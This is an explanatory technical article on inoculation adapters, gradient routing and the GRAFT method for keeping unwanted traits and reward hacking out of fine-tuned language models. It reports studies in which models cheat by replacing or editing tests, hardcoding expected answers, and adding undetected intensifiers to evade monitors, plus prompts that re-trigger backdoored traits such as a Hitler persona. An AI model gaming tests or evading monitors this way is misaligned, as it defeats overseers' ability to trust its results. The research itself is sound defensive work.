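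Riché and colleagues tested whether the adapter has to carry the unwanted trait itself. A frozen adapter with random weights, scaled to the same overall size, gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning, so the presence of an adapter alone doesn't help. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait, such as writing in capitals when the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment from financial advice, suppressed the unwanted trait somewhat in several setups, but much less than an adapter trained on the unwanted trait did. In most setups, the adapter trained on the unwanted trait also lowered the loss at the very start of training, as the gradient argument predicts.

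In six setups, Riché and colleagues trained a second inoculation adapter on the task's own questions, with the answers rewritten to show only the unwanted trait. On average, it suppressed the trait no better than the adapter trained on unrelated text. A developer could therefore make one inoculation adapter for a common unwanted trait and reuse it across tasks.

### Withholding a new skill

The cipher setup tests whether the method can keep out a skill as well as a habit. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word 7 places forward in the alphabet, the second letter 8 places, and so on, restarting at 7 with each new word. "Chat", the French for cat, becomes "jpjd". The task data were 50,000 answers in enciphered French, so no plain French words appeared during fine-tuning.

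Inoculation prompting didn't work here because Llama-3.1-70B couldn't write in this cipher on request. Even with the rule in the prompt, the enciphered words stayed improbable, so the gradients stayed large. An inoculation adapter could learn the cipher from separate examples. With that adapter attached, the task adapter only had to learn to answer in French. After the inoculation adapter was removed, the model answered in plain French and didn't reliably use the cipher.

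However, even ordinary fine-tuning taught only a weak version of the skill that the method kept out. The deciphered French scored close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and just above 0.20 after all 50,000. The tests measured whether the models used the cipher, but not how quickly they would have learned it with more training.

For hate speech, inoculation prompting failed because the model refused to comply with the prompt, but inoculation adapters suppressed the trait. The Gemma model needed an extra training stage because it had not been trained to follow instructions. An inoculation adapter trained on sycophantic answers would also have learned to follow instructions, so the task adapter would have learned less instruction-following. Riché and colleagues therefore first trained a temporary LoRA on instruction-following and kept it attached while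 they trained the inoculation adapter on sycophancy. Inoculation adapters, including the gated variants, were the only methods that suppressed any of Gemma's sycophancy.

### Gated variants

The plain inoculation adapter runs at full strength on every token, whether or not the unwanted trait is relevant there. The gated inoculation adapter, or GIA, learns when to turn it down. For a token's vector x, a small trainable gate computes

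g(x) = σ(Wx + b),

where σ squeezes each entry to between 0 and 1, and the adapter's output becomes B(g(x) ⊙ Ax). Each of the adapter's r directions therefore has its own volume control. The gates start half open and train at 30 times the task adapter's learning rate.

The toy model shows why the gate has to learn faster than r, the adapter that the developer keeps. With w = 1, a frozen f = 2 and a gate at 0.5, the output is 2 and the target is 3. Training can close the gap by opening the gate fully or by raising r to 1. If the gate opens first, r stays near 0 and discarding f removes the trait. If r rises first, half of the trait ends up in r and remains after f is discarded.

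The complementary-gated version, CGIA, turns the task adapter down wherever it turns the inoculation adapter up:

B_IA( g ⊙ A_IA x ) + B_task( (1 − g) ⊙ A_task x ).

Where g is 0.9, the inoculation adapter contributes 90% of its output and the task adapter 10%, so the task adapter receives only a tenth of the gradient. At deployment, the developer discards the gates and the inoculation adapter, and the task adapter runs at full strength.

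Both variants kept more of the wanted trait than the plain version did. GIA kept about as much as preventative steering did and suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly. CGIA kept about as much as unprotected fine-tuning did and suppressed the unwanted trait roughly as strongly as preventative steering. A developer has to choose between them before training on the task, and there is no good way yet to predict which will suit a given pair of traits.

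### When a cue brings the trait back

The gradient argument applies only while the prompt or the adapter is present, and in these methods it is present on every training example. If a prompt raises the probability of the unwanted answer to 0.70, the remaining gradient still pushes the model toward the trait, and the model can fit the data by showing the trait only when that prompt appears. Riché and Warncke have argued that any fixed training prompt can have this effect, even on traits it doesn't mention. If so, some of the apparent success of inoculation comes from testing the model under conditions that differ from its training.

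The evidence strongly supports this objection for inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues themselves reported that a suitable system prompt could fairly easily return inoculated models to the unwanted behavior. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found harmful answers in 1.2% of cases with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt restored.

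Restoring that prompt means openly asking for bad behavior, so it's more worrying when innocent prompts have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included a small set of answers in the persona of Hitler. Without inoculation, the models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when questions used the training data's distinctive format. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and prompts that shared only a few words with it, or asked for the opposite, also brought the persona back at substantial rates. Researchers call a prompt that triggers the trait without asking for it a surprising backdoor. The effect depends on the wording of the inoculation prompt, and with a different one, only close matches restored the persona.

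Dubiński and colleagues found weaker backdoors when the training resembled how companies train models. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then restored the inoculation prompt and asked it other questions. It gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Deleting the reasoning but keeping its empty markers gave a rate of 6.3%, so the format alone may account for part of the drop.

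The model's internal state predicts which prompts will bring back the unwanted trait better than the prompts' wording does. Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's internal vector just before it began to answer and compared it with the average during inoculated training. In Qwen2.5-7B, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often a prompt brought back harmful answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the prompt's text. For models inoculated against writing in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. These correlations don't establish that the internal state causes the relapse.

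Several groups have tried to narrow the trigger. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties the unwanted behavior to a newly created token instead of an English phrase, but related cues still raised the rate of misaligned behavior from 0.21 to as much as 0.51. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, had more success using a few examples known to be free of the unwanted trait. They paired these examples, which were 5% of the data, with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. Across six setups, the unwanted trait appeared less often under prompts that didn't request it, and the models kept more of the wanted trait. Letting contaminated examples into the clean set brought much of the unwanted trait back.

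An advantage of inoculation adapters is that the developer deletes them before deployment. If the task adapter makes a trait depend on the inoculation adapter, this deletion removes the trigger, and no user can type it back in. Riché and colleagues also suggest that whatever the task adapter learns of the trait will build on the inoculation adapter's output and become useless without it. But the findings of Kwon and colleagues suggest that a prompt might put the model into an internal state close to the one the inoculation adapter produced, which could bring the trait back. Nobody has tested this directly.

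Riché and colleagues looked for backdoors in three setups where inoculation prompting was known to create them. They compared neutral prompts with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, used its keywords harmlessly or mentioned the subject of the task data. In the two emergent-misalignment setups, they collected 1,920 answers for this test. A fair measure has to allow for prompts that affect the untrained model too, so they define the strength of a backdoor as

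[U(P, trained) − U(N, trained)] − [U(P, base) − U(N, base)],

where U is the rate of the unwanted trait, P is the suspect prompt and N is a neutral one. If a prompt raises the rate from 5% to 30% in the trained model and from 2% to 10% in the base model, the strength is 25 − 8 = 17 percentage points.

With inoculation prompting, the unwanted trait appeared under all four kinds of suspect prompt. The plain inoculation adapter added no visible backdoors in any of the three setups. GIA added a few weak ones in one setup, and CGIA added clear ones in two, though these were much weaker than those from inoculation prompting. Keeping more of the wanted trait therefore reduced the protection against backdoors.

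Handwritten prompts can miss unexpected kinds of backdoors, so in two of the setups Riché and colleagues also had another AI model search for them. This model held 20 ten-turn conversations with each trained model, trying to draw out harmful behavior. The researchers then pooled the 50 worst prompts found for each model and tested every model on the whole pool. Models trained with the plain adapter or GIA gave no more harmful answers than the base model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, which is fair for a search of that size.

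Prompts that openly request the unwanted trait could still bring it out after every version of the method and, to a lesser extent, after fine-tuning on clean data. Riché and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning of any kind partly undoes the model's training to refuse.

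## Gradient masks that decide which adapter learns

A developer has to train an inoculation adapter on examples of the unwanted trait before the main training begins. In reinforcement learning, those examples may not exist yet, because the model discovers ways to cheat during training. Gradient routing trains both adapters at the same time and controls which adapter each example can change.

Cloud and colleagues define it on the network's computational graph, in which each node is an intermediate result and each edge shows that one result feeds into another. Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient at a node v by adding up what comes back from every node u that uses v's output. Gradient routing multiplies each of these contributions by a weight α, which the developer chooses for that edge and for that training example zᵢ:

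∂̃L(zᵢ)/∂̃v = Σ_u α^i_(v,u) · ∂̃L(zᵢ)/∂̃u · ∂u(zᵢ)/∂v.

The tildes mark gradients that have already passed through masks. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along that edge, and a negative α reverses the update, so the weights behind that edge move in the direction that increases the example's loss.

The code takes one extra line per masked layer. It replaces an activation a with

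m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where m is the mask and "stop" passes a value forward but lets no gradient back. The two parts always add up to a, so the model's output doesn't depend on m, but only the first part carries a gradient. Storing a separate weight for every edge and every example would take far too much memory. In practice there is one mask for each category of data, and it covers only a few layers.

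### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud and colleagues first used gradient routing to remove a topic from a small language model in 2024. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by another language model, and chose trees as the topic to remove. Any story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals went into the forget set, which made up 20% of the data. The procedure had three steps:

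1. Expand: add 64 new neurons to the feed-forward part of each of the first five blocks. The model had eight blocks and 28 million parameters.
2. Route: train the whole model from scratch on 400,000 stories. On tokens typical of the forget stories, let the new neurons learn normally, but shrink or reverse the gradients reaching the original neurons in those five blocks.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune on 64 stories without trees to repair the damage. This usually took two steps or fewer.

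Each token's mask weight depended on how typical the token was of the forget stories. "Tree" never occurs in the other stories, so its weight for the original neurons was −0.75. "Bird" occurs in both sets but is about four times as common in the forget stories, and its weight works out at about 0.27. The weight for "mom" was close to 1, the value for ordinary training.

As a control, the researchers added, deleted and repaired the same number of neurons in a model trained without routing. Deleting them made almost no difference, so routing had put the knowledge of trees into the new neurons.

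They also compared the routed model with one trained without any forget stories and one trained on all the stories and then put through RMU. RMU is a post-hoc unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the forget data. They then fine-tuned each model on 64 forget stories. When every forget story had a label, the model trained without forget stories was the hardest to retrain. RMU had raised the loss on forget stories the most, but retraining undid most of that increase.

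After retraining, the routed model still had a higher loss on forget stories than the RMU model. But ablation had made the routed model worse at stories in general, and after correcting for this, the two methods did equally well. Cloud's coauthor Alex Turner said in a talk that the routed model did much better than RMU in this test, which fits the raw losses better than the corrected ones.

Ablation visibly damaged the model's writing. Asked to continue a story about a kind girl named Lily, the ablated model wrote "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". The model trained without any forget stories wrote fluently, but when a story began with a big oak tree, it treated the tree as a character named Bob. The more data the researchers routed, the worse the model became at ordinary stories. The method looked better when only some of the forget stories had labels, because it then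 removed more than filtering did.

### Where to put the mask

In these experiments the masks were on activations, the outputs of the neurons. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead compute all the gradients normally and then set some parameters' gradients to zero. A network with three weights is enough to show that the two approaches aren't equivalent.

Let an earlier weight e produce the value x = e. A neuron with input weight u and output weight v has the activation a = u·x and adds v·a to x, so the output is y = x + v·a. With e = 1, u = 2 and v = 0.5, y is 2. The target is 4 and the loss is ½(y − 4)², so the gradient at y is −2. Suppose the developer wants this example to update e but not u or v.

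| Method | Output | Gradient for v | Gradient for u | Gradient for e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 2 | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| Zero the neuron's parameter gradients | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Cut the backward signal at a | 2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Make the neuron inactive | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Only the method in the second row does what the developer wants. If the signal is cut at a, the output weight v still learns, because its gradient is the signal at y times the value of a, and the cut changes neither. Also, e gets the wrong gradient, because the cut leaves out the part of e's effect on the output that runs through the neuron. Making the neuron inactive keeps both of its weights fixed but changes the output, so e also learns to replace the neuron's contribution.

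Shilov and colleagues tested both kinds of mask on models of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. With activation masking, the model's final losses on biology and on everything else were about as high as those of a model trained without the biology articles when it was 20% of the way through its run. Masking parameters hurt general knowledge about as much as training with 5% less compute. The activation version also left some layers unmasked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the mask is applied.

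DEMix, which Cloud and colleagues used as a baseline, takes the older approach of switching modules off entirely. Each layer has one feed-forward network for retain data and another for forget data, and only one runs on any example. If a forest story has no label, the retain network must predict it alone and so learns about forests. Under gradient routing, both parts run, so the forget part can contribute to the prediction, much as a frozen inoculation adapter does.

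### One training step of GRAFT

Ward and colleagues apply gradient routing to fine-tuning pretrained language models with a method called GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning). GRAFT freezes the base model and adds a retain adapter and a forget adapter of the same size to each block. The adapters are MLPs because LoRAs separated the behaviors less well.

GRAFT is mainly a method for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. GRAFT modifies a standard algorithm called GRPO, in which the model answers each prompt several times and each answer's reward is compared with the rewards of the others in its group. GRAFT also needs a monitor, a classifier that flags answers containing the unwanted behavior. The monitor may miss some kinds of cheating.

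One training step goes like this:

1. With both adapters active, the model answers prompts from the target environment, the task that the developer wants it to learn. For Qwen3-8B, each round has 1,024 of these answers, 16 to a prompt.
2. With only the retain adapter active, the model answers prompts from a second task, the anchor environment. Qwen3-8B writes 64 of these per round.
3. The monitor flags any target answers in which it detects cheating.
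4. Each answer gets an advantage, a number that is positive if training should make the answer more likely and negative if less. It is the answer's reward minus the average reward of the unflagged answers in its group, divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the group. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)
5. The retain adapter's gradient counts each unflagged answer once, each anchor answer once, and flagged answers not at all.
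6. The forget adapter's gradient counts each unflagged answer once and each flagged answer twice. Anchor answers don't count, since the forget adapter was inactive for them.
7. A modified version of the Adam optimizer updates both adapters.

If N is the number of target and anchor answers together, and each L is a sum of losses over answers, the gradients in steps 5 and 6 are

g_R = (1/N) ∇_R [ L_unflagged + 0·L_flagged + L_anchor ]

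g_F = (1/N) ∇_F [ L_unflagged + 2·L_flagged ].

After the last step, the developer ablates the forget adapter.

The loss for a single answer is essentially minus its advantage times the average of a ratio over its tokens. The ratio is each token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the answer, and a clipping rule keeps training from pushing it too far at once. The rewards of other answers affect this loss only through the advantage, so once the advantages are fixed, the batch loss is a sum over answers, as routing requires.

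Since the masks act on parameter gradients, the forget adapter gets a correct gradient even on flagged answers. In Qwen3-8B, the gradient for the forget adapter in an early block must pass back through the retain adapters in all the later blocks, and GRAFT does not block it.

The method also works on a fixed dataset. The examples then come from the dataset instead of the model, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and step 4 is skipped.

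### A batch worked by hand

In one of Ward and colleagues' small test environments, the model answers simple questions about objects. A correct answer earns 1 point. On questions about color, the model can hack the reward by adding intensifiers ("indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite"), and each different one earns another 0.1. The monitor detects all of them except "indeed".

Suppose the model gives four answers to "What color is a banana?" and the monitor flags one. The unflagged rewards are 1.0, 1.1 and 0, which average 0.7. The standard deviation of all four rewards is 0.464. The last column shows the advantages that ordinary GRPO would compute if the developer instead subtracted 2 points from any flagged answer.

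| Answer | Flagged? | Reward | GRAFT advantage | Weight in retain update | Weight in forget update | Advantage with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | No | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | Yes | 1.1 | 0.86 | 0 | 1.73 | −1.47 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | No | 1.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| A banana is green. | No | 0 | −1.51 | −1.51 | −1.51 | −0.37 |

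With the penalty, "actually" becomes the worst answer and "indeed" the best, so training teaches the model to cheat in the one way the monitor can't detect. This happened when Ward and colleagues used a penalty in this environment. In GRAFT, "actually" and "indeed" get the same reward and the same advantage. The monitor's output only determines which adapter learns, so the model gets no extra reward for evading the monitor.

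The retain adapter gets a positive update for "indeed", because nothing flagged that answer. As with an inoculation adapter, that update is smaller if training on "actually" has already taught the forget adapter to use intensifiers in general.

Leaving the reward unchanged also means that nothing discourages the model with both adapters from cheating. If it comes to cheat on every prompt, the retain adapter has no honest answers to learn from. This happened in one version of a number-sorting task, where a penalty led to slightly better sorting than GRAFT did. A developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

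### Why flagged answers don't count toward the average

Ordinary GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, which in the banana example is 0.8 instead of 0.7. The three unflagged advantages would then be 0.43, 0.65 and −1.73, which add up to −0.65 instead of zero. Flagged answers tend to have high rewards, which is why training teaches the model to cheat, so the advantages used to train the retain adapter would usually add up to a negative number. Ward and colleagues found that this made the model less stable once they removed the forget adapter.

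There is a further reason to leave flagged answers out of the average. Let P be the total probability of unflagged answers, m their average reward, and b whatever number is subtracted from each reward. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the retain adapter's average update is in the direction

Σ pᵢ (rᵢ − b) ∇log pᵢ = P·∇m + (m − b)·∇P,

where the sum runs over unflagged answers only. The first term improves the reward among unflagged answers. The second changes how often the model gives unflagged answers at all. If b is the average over the whole group and cheating pays, then b is larger than m, and the second term pushes P down. The retain adapter would be learning to give more answers of the flagged kind, without having had an update from a single one of them. Setting b = m makes this term vanish.

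Ward and colleagues defend their change by citing the standard result that the number subtracted doesn't affect what a policy learns on average. But this result holds only if every answer has the same weight. The two adapters together meet this condition, because every target answer has a total weight of 2, but the retain adapter alone does not. So I think the change matters more than their argument implies.

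If a group has only one unflagged answer, that answer's reward equals the unflagged average, so its advantage is zero. If a group has no unflagged answers, GRAFT uses the whole group's average instead.

### Why flagged updates count double

An unflagged answer updates both adapters, r and f, while a flagged answer updates only f. In the toy model with the output (w + r + f)·x, updating both moves the output twice as far as updating f alone. If flagged answers had a weight of 1, the model would learn detected cheating at about half the speed of undetected cheating. Training would again favor cheating that the monitor can't detect, though less strongly than it does with a penalty. Doubling the update to f for flagged answers corrects for this.

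The same holds for real adapters if each contributes about equally to a change in the output, so Ward and colleagues make them the same size. They expect GRAFT to work with adapters of different sizes too, but haven't tested this.

### Why Adam needs changing

Adam would undo part of this weighting. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient g, and a running average v of the squared gradient:

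m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Adam then moves the weight by η·m/√v, apart from a correction for the first few steps and a tiny constant. (This m is not the average reward above.) If every gradient doubles, m doubles and v quadruples, so √v also doubles and the step stays the same. *Adam* (2014) lists this invariance among the method's advantages. *Unit Scaling* (2023) specifies that the cancellation is exact only when the factor stays constant throughout training.

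If the monitor flagged every answer, Adam would cancel the doubling completely. In a mixed batch, a flagged answer still counts twice as much as an unflagged one within the forget adapter, but Adam rescales the total. Suppose a batch has four answers, none of them anchors, and each pushes some weight equally hard, so that the average gradient without routing is 1. If one answer is flagged, the retain adapter's gradient is 0.75 and the forget adapter's is 1.25. Once the running averages settle, m equals √v in both adapters, so both move by the full η. If three answers are flagged, the gradients are 0.25 and 1.75, but both adapters still move by η, so the retain adapter learns from one answer as fast as it would normally learn from four.

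Ward and colleagues fix this by computing v from the unrouted gradient ḡ, the one that both adapters would have had if every answer had a weight of 1:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ḡ².

In the example, √v is now 1 for both adapters. They move by 0.75η and 1.25η when one answer is flagged, and by 0.25η and 1.75η when three are flagged. The total is 2η in both cases, the same as without routing. The retain adapter's ḡ averages over target and anchor answers, while the forget adapter's averages over target answers only.

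This method needs several gradients per batch instead of the usual one. A simple implementation would run the model separately for each gradient, but Ward and colleagues wrote custom code that avoids most of the extra work. They estimate that learning from one answer takes about as much compute as it does in ordinary adapter training.

### Training the retain adapter alone

The model always produces target answers with both adapters active, so these answers never show how the retain adapter performs alone. In the toy model, r and f must add up to 2. Setting r = 5 and f = −3 meets this requirement, but ablating f then gives an output of 6 instead of the target 3. Anchor updates guard against such results by training the model in the form that the developer will deploy. Shilov and colleagues do something similar in pretraining by setting the forget parameters to zero during the forward pass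 on text labeled as safe.

The anchor task should resemble the target task but offer no way to cheat. Qwen3-8B's target task was an arithmetic puzzle in Python, which it could cheat on by editing the test. For its anchor task, Ward and colleagues used programming problems from LeetCode, a coding-interview practice site. They couldn't find a suitable second task for their six small environments, so the model answered the same prompts with only the retain adapter active, and flagged answers lost 2 points. This brings back the penalty, but only for the anchor answers, which were 128 of every 640.

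It isn't clear how much anchoring matters. Qwen3-8B solved 79.2% of the puzzles with anchor updates and 77.8% without them, which is no real difference, and it rarely cheated either way. In the small environments, training without anchor updates brought performance on the intended task close to zero in two cases and below the untrained model's in a third. The models in those environments had 135 million parameters and trained for 500 to 2,000 steps, while Qwen3-8B trained for 200. Ward and colleagues suspect that the larger model would also need anchoring if it trained for longer.

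Some cheating in the anchor data may be tolerable when the dataset is fixed. In an experiment on recorded coding sessions, Ward and colleagues drew anchor examples at random from the unlabeled data, about 44% of which contained reward hacking, but the anchor examples made up only 1% of that data. Cheating in the anchor data would be riskier in reinforcement learning. If the model cheats in an anchor answer and earns a high reward, the retain adapter becomes more likely to cheat in the next round of anchor answers, so cheating can increase over successive rounds.

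## Tests on reward hacking learned during fine-tuning

Ward and colleagues chose to test GRAFT in reinforcement-learning experiments where the obvious alternative, penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects, teaches the model to cheat in ways that the monitor doesn't detect. They didn't measure how often this happens in practice, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes the general understanding of how to train with monitors as limited. The results therefore don't show how often a developer would need GRAFT.

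### A puzzle that comes with its own test

Qwen3-8B learned an arithmetic puzzle from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model gets some numbers and a target, such as 44, 19 and 35 with a target of 98, and must write an expression that reaches the target using each number once. It receives two short Python files, one with a blank for the expression and one with the test, and returns edited versions of both. Training rewards any answer that passes the returned test, so the model can earn full reward by returning a test that accepts everything. Running the original test shows exactly which answers solve the puzzle, but training never uses its results.

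Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the puzzle, and only two learned to use the loophole by themselves. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to use the loophole. During subsequent reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's rate of cheating peaked at 80 to 90%.

Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same solutions so that it would reliably try to cheat, and treated the result as their base model. This model cheated on 4.7% of puzzles. It solved 60.2% on a version of the puzzle without the two files, where cheating is impossible. It cheated in three main ways: replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check on which numbers it used, or swapping the puzzle for an easier one. The monitor caught every replaced test and nothing else.

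With no intervention, the model learned to replace the test in most of its answers. Two of the three training runs collapsed, and the model solved far fewer problems honestly than the base model did. With a penalty for flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the number check in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and with either method the model solved fewer problems honestly than it did with GRAFT.

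Before ablation, the GRAFT models replaced the test on up to 38% of puzzles. After ablation, they cheated on 1.6% (standard error 0.4 points) and solved 79.2% (standard error 1.0 points), averaged over eight runs. The paper's main text gives the improvement in solving as roughly 16 points, but 79.2% is 19 points above the base model's solve rate. Routing explains the low rate of cheating but not the higher solve rate. When both adapters learned from every answer and the researchers ablated one at the end, the model solved about as many puzzles but cheated on roughly 22%.

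During GRAFT training, the model never learned to cheat in ways the monitor couldn't detect, even with both adapters active. Replacing the test already earned full reward, so other tricks would have earned nothing more. This is an advantage over a penalty, but it also means the experiment didn't test whether ablation removes undetected cheating that the model has already learned.

Ward and colleagues also ranked the models by a score that a developer could observe, the rate of passing the returned test minus twice the rate of detected cheating. Among the methods other than GRAFT, a penalized model that cheated on 28% of puzzles ranked highest. A developer using this ranking might prefer that model to one trained with GRAFT, because undetected cheating raises the passing rate.

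Better detection would have made GRAFT unnecessary in Countdown-Code. All cheating there involves tampering with a file, so a simple comparison with the originals catches it. When Khalifa and colleagues penalized every kind of tampering in Qwen2.5-7B, cheating fell below 20% and honest solving kept improving. When they removed the cheating examples from the initial fine-tuning data, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the most of any method they tried.

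GRAFT's lead over inoculation prompting also disappeared in a milder version of the task. Ward and colleagues told the model in half of the prompts that the test was read-only, and stopped rewarding tampering on those prompts. The model could then practice honest solving even if it cheated whenever cheating was rewarded. Every method reached about the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT at limiting cheating. It did so even though the researchers had not tuned its learning rate, as they had for GRAFT, the penalty and preventative steering, but had used the rate from training with no intervention.

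### Whether the cheating carries over to other tasks

If the forget adapter had learned only to replace one particular test, ablating it would do little for a model that encounters new loopholes after deployment. Ward and colleagues therefore tested the same models on two other sets of Python problems: HumanEval, a collection of short functions, and a version of LeetCode that allows cheating. Both used nearly the same two-file format as the puzzle. The hack rates in the table are the sums of rates for several kinds of cheating, which Ward and colleagues counted separately.

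| Training | HumanEval solved (%) | HumanEval hacked (%) | LeetCode tests passed (%) | LeetCode hacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.5 | 1.4 | 28.7 | 11.5 |
| No intervention | 44.6 | 29.2 | 19.5 | 62.9 |
| Reward penalty | 70.7 | 7.4 | 25.5 | 39.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 61.1 | 6.0 | 26.3 | 24.8 |
| Both adapters learn everything, one ablated | 72.5 | 3.0 | 29.0 | 24.5 |
| GRAFT, before ablation | 67.0 | 8.7 | 27.2 | 39.6 |
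| GRAFT, after ablation | 68.9 | 1.2 | 31.3 | 9.9 |
| Anchor task only | 75.1 | 0.7 | 46.4 | 8.8 |

On LeetCode, the GRAFT model with both adapters active cheated mostly by writing the visible test's expected answers into its program. It can't have learned this trick from the puzzle, where each prompt is a single problem with no held-back tests. So the forget adapter had learned something broader than the cheating that the monitor flagged, and ablating the adapter brought the cheating rate back to about the base model's. On HumanEval, the model cheated mostly by replacing the tests, as it had done in training. The effect there was smaller and varied a lot across the eight runs, with an average of 8.7% and a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

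The transfer depended heavily on the format. Ward and colleagues tried five prompts that differed more from the training format. When the model could see the LeetCode tests but not edit them, it still hardcoded the expected answers 40.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the base model. With the other four prompts, it cheated at a rate within about 2 points of the base model's. There was then almost no cheating for ablation to remove, but ablation still lowered performance on the task by 3 to 7 points, evidently because the forget adapter also held some of what the model had learned about programming.

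Training on the LeetCode anchor problems alone, with no chance to cheat and no monitor (last row of the table), gave the best performance on both sets and the least cheating, surpassing GRAFT. That training was direct practice for the LeetCode test, whereas GRAFT devoted only 64 of every 1,088 answers to anchor problems. On the arithmetic puzzle, anchor training alone improved performance only slightly. A developer who has a related task without loopholes should still try training on it first.

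### Six small environments

The smallest model Ward and colleagues trained, SmolLM2-135M, did learn undetected cheating alongside the detected kind in some environments, so these experiments directly test whether the undetected cheating can be removed. In object_qa, the environment with the banana question, intensifiers earn extra reward on questions about an object's color but not its size or category. The untrained model already used intensifiers in 8% of its answers, mostly "indeed", the one the monitor misses.

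With no intervention, the model learned to add both "indeed" and "actually". With a penalty for flagged answers, it consistently added "indeed". With GRAFT, it also used intensifiers freely while both adapters were active, but it did not favor the undetected word. Ablation removed the intensifiers. Some questions, such as those about the color of a jacket, have no correct answer, so even a perfect model would score below 1.

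The other five environments follow the same plan. In each, cheating pays on about half of the prompts.

| Task | What earns extra reward | When it pays | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase | Repeating it more than once | The prompt says "exactly one time" | Repeats with other words in between |
| Add two three-digit numbers | Intensifiers | The sum is over 1,000 | Intensifiers other than "indeed" |
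| Sort a list of numbers | Copying the list unsorted | The prompt gives no output format | Copies with, for example, commas added |
| Answer questions about objects | Intensifiers | The question is about color | "Indeed" on its own |
| Say which country a city is in | Intensifiers | The city is in the Americas | Intensifiers other than "indeed" |
| Answer a boss or a student about objects | Flattering words such as "lovely" | The question is open-ended | Any flattery without "beautiful" |

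Penalties and discarding flagged answers before each update both led to high rates of undetected cheating. Training both adapters on all the data and then ablating one left both detected and undetected cheating in place. GRAFT had the lowest cheating rate of all the methods, and its models did better at the intended tasks than the untrained model, averaged over three runs.

These results depend on how Ward and colleagues designed the monitors. They adjusted the environments until training with no intervention led to frequent detected cheating and a penalty failed to stop the undetected kind. They say they didn't choose the blind spots to suit GRAFT, and they also tested it after swapping the kinds of cheating the monitor caught with the kinds it missed. After the swap, GRAFT still reduced cheating to about zero in the city and boss-and-student environments, but in the addition environment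 the ablated model cheated about 60% of the time.

GRAFT models frequently did worse at the intended task than penalized ones. One likely cause is that unflagged answers update both adapters, so part of the useful skill is learned by the forget adapter and lost when that adapter is removed. In some environments, the ablated model's cheating also subsided only after the reward had stopped rising, so a developer would have to keep training past that point.

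GRAFT failed on one version of the sorting task. Normally, an instruction about the output format lets the model identify the prompts on which copying isn't rewarded. Ward and colleagues removed this instruction, so the only remaining difference was a subtle one, that the largest number came first in those lists. The model didn't learn to use this difference and copied every list, which left the retain adapter no sorted lists to learn from. A penalty did slightly better because it gave the model an incentive to sort, whereas GRAFT can't correct a reward that eliminates the wanted behavior.

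The main versions of these experiments used a penalty in the anchor updates. In further experiments, Ward and colleagues replaced those updates with training on the prompts where cheating isn't rewarded. GRAFT models still didn't cheat after ablation, even with 16 ordinary answers for each anchor answer, whereas penalties failed to eliminate cheating in five of the six environments even when anchors made up half of the training. The improvement on the tasks is harder to attribute to GRAFT in this version, because training on the anchor prompts alone often produced it too.

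### Coding agents told to cheat

For their largest model, Qwen3-32B, Ward and colleagues used recorded transcripts instead of reinforcement learning. The transcripts come from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 331 computer tasks with exploitable grading. Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, worked on these tasks through a command line. The dataset has 3,632 transcripts in which they exploited the grading and 2,352 in which they did the work honestly.

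Ward and colleagues trained on 232 of the tasks and kept 99 for testing. Half of the training transcripts contained reward hacking, and they labeled a random fifth of those, or 10% of all the data. About 44% of the unlabeled transcripts also contained hacking. GRAFT routed the labeled transcripts to the forget adapter and let nearly all the others update both adapters.

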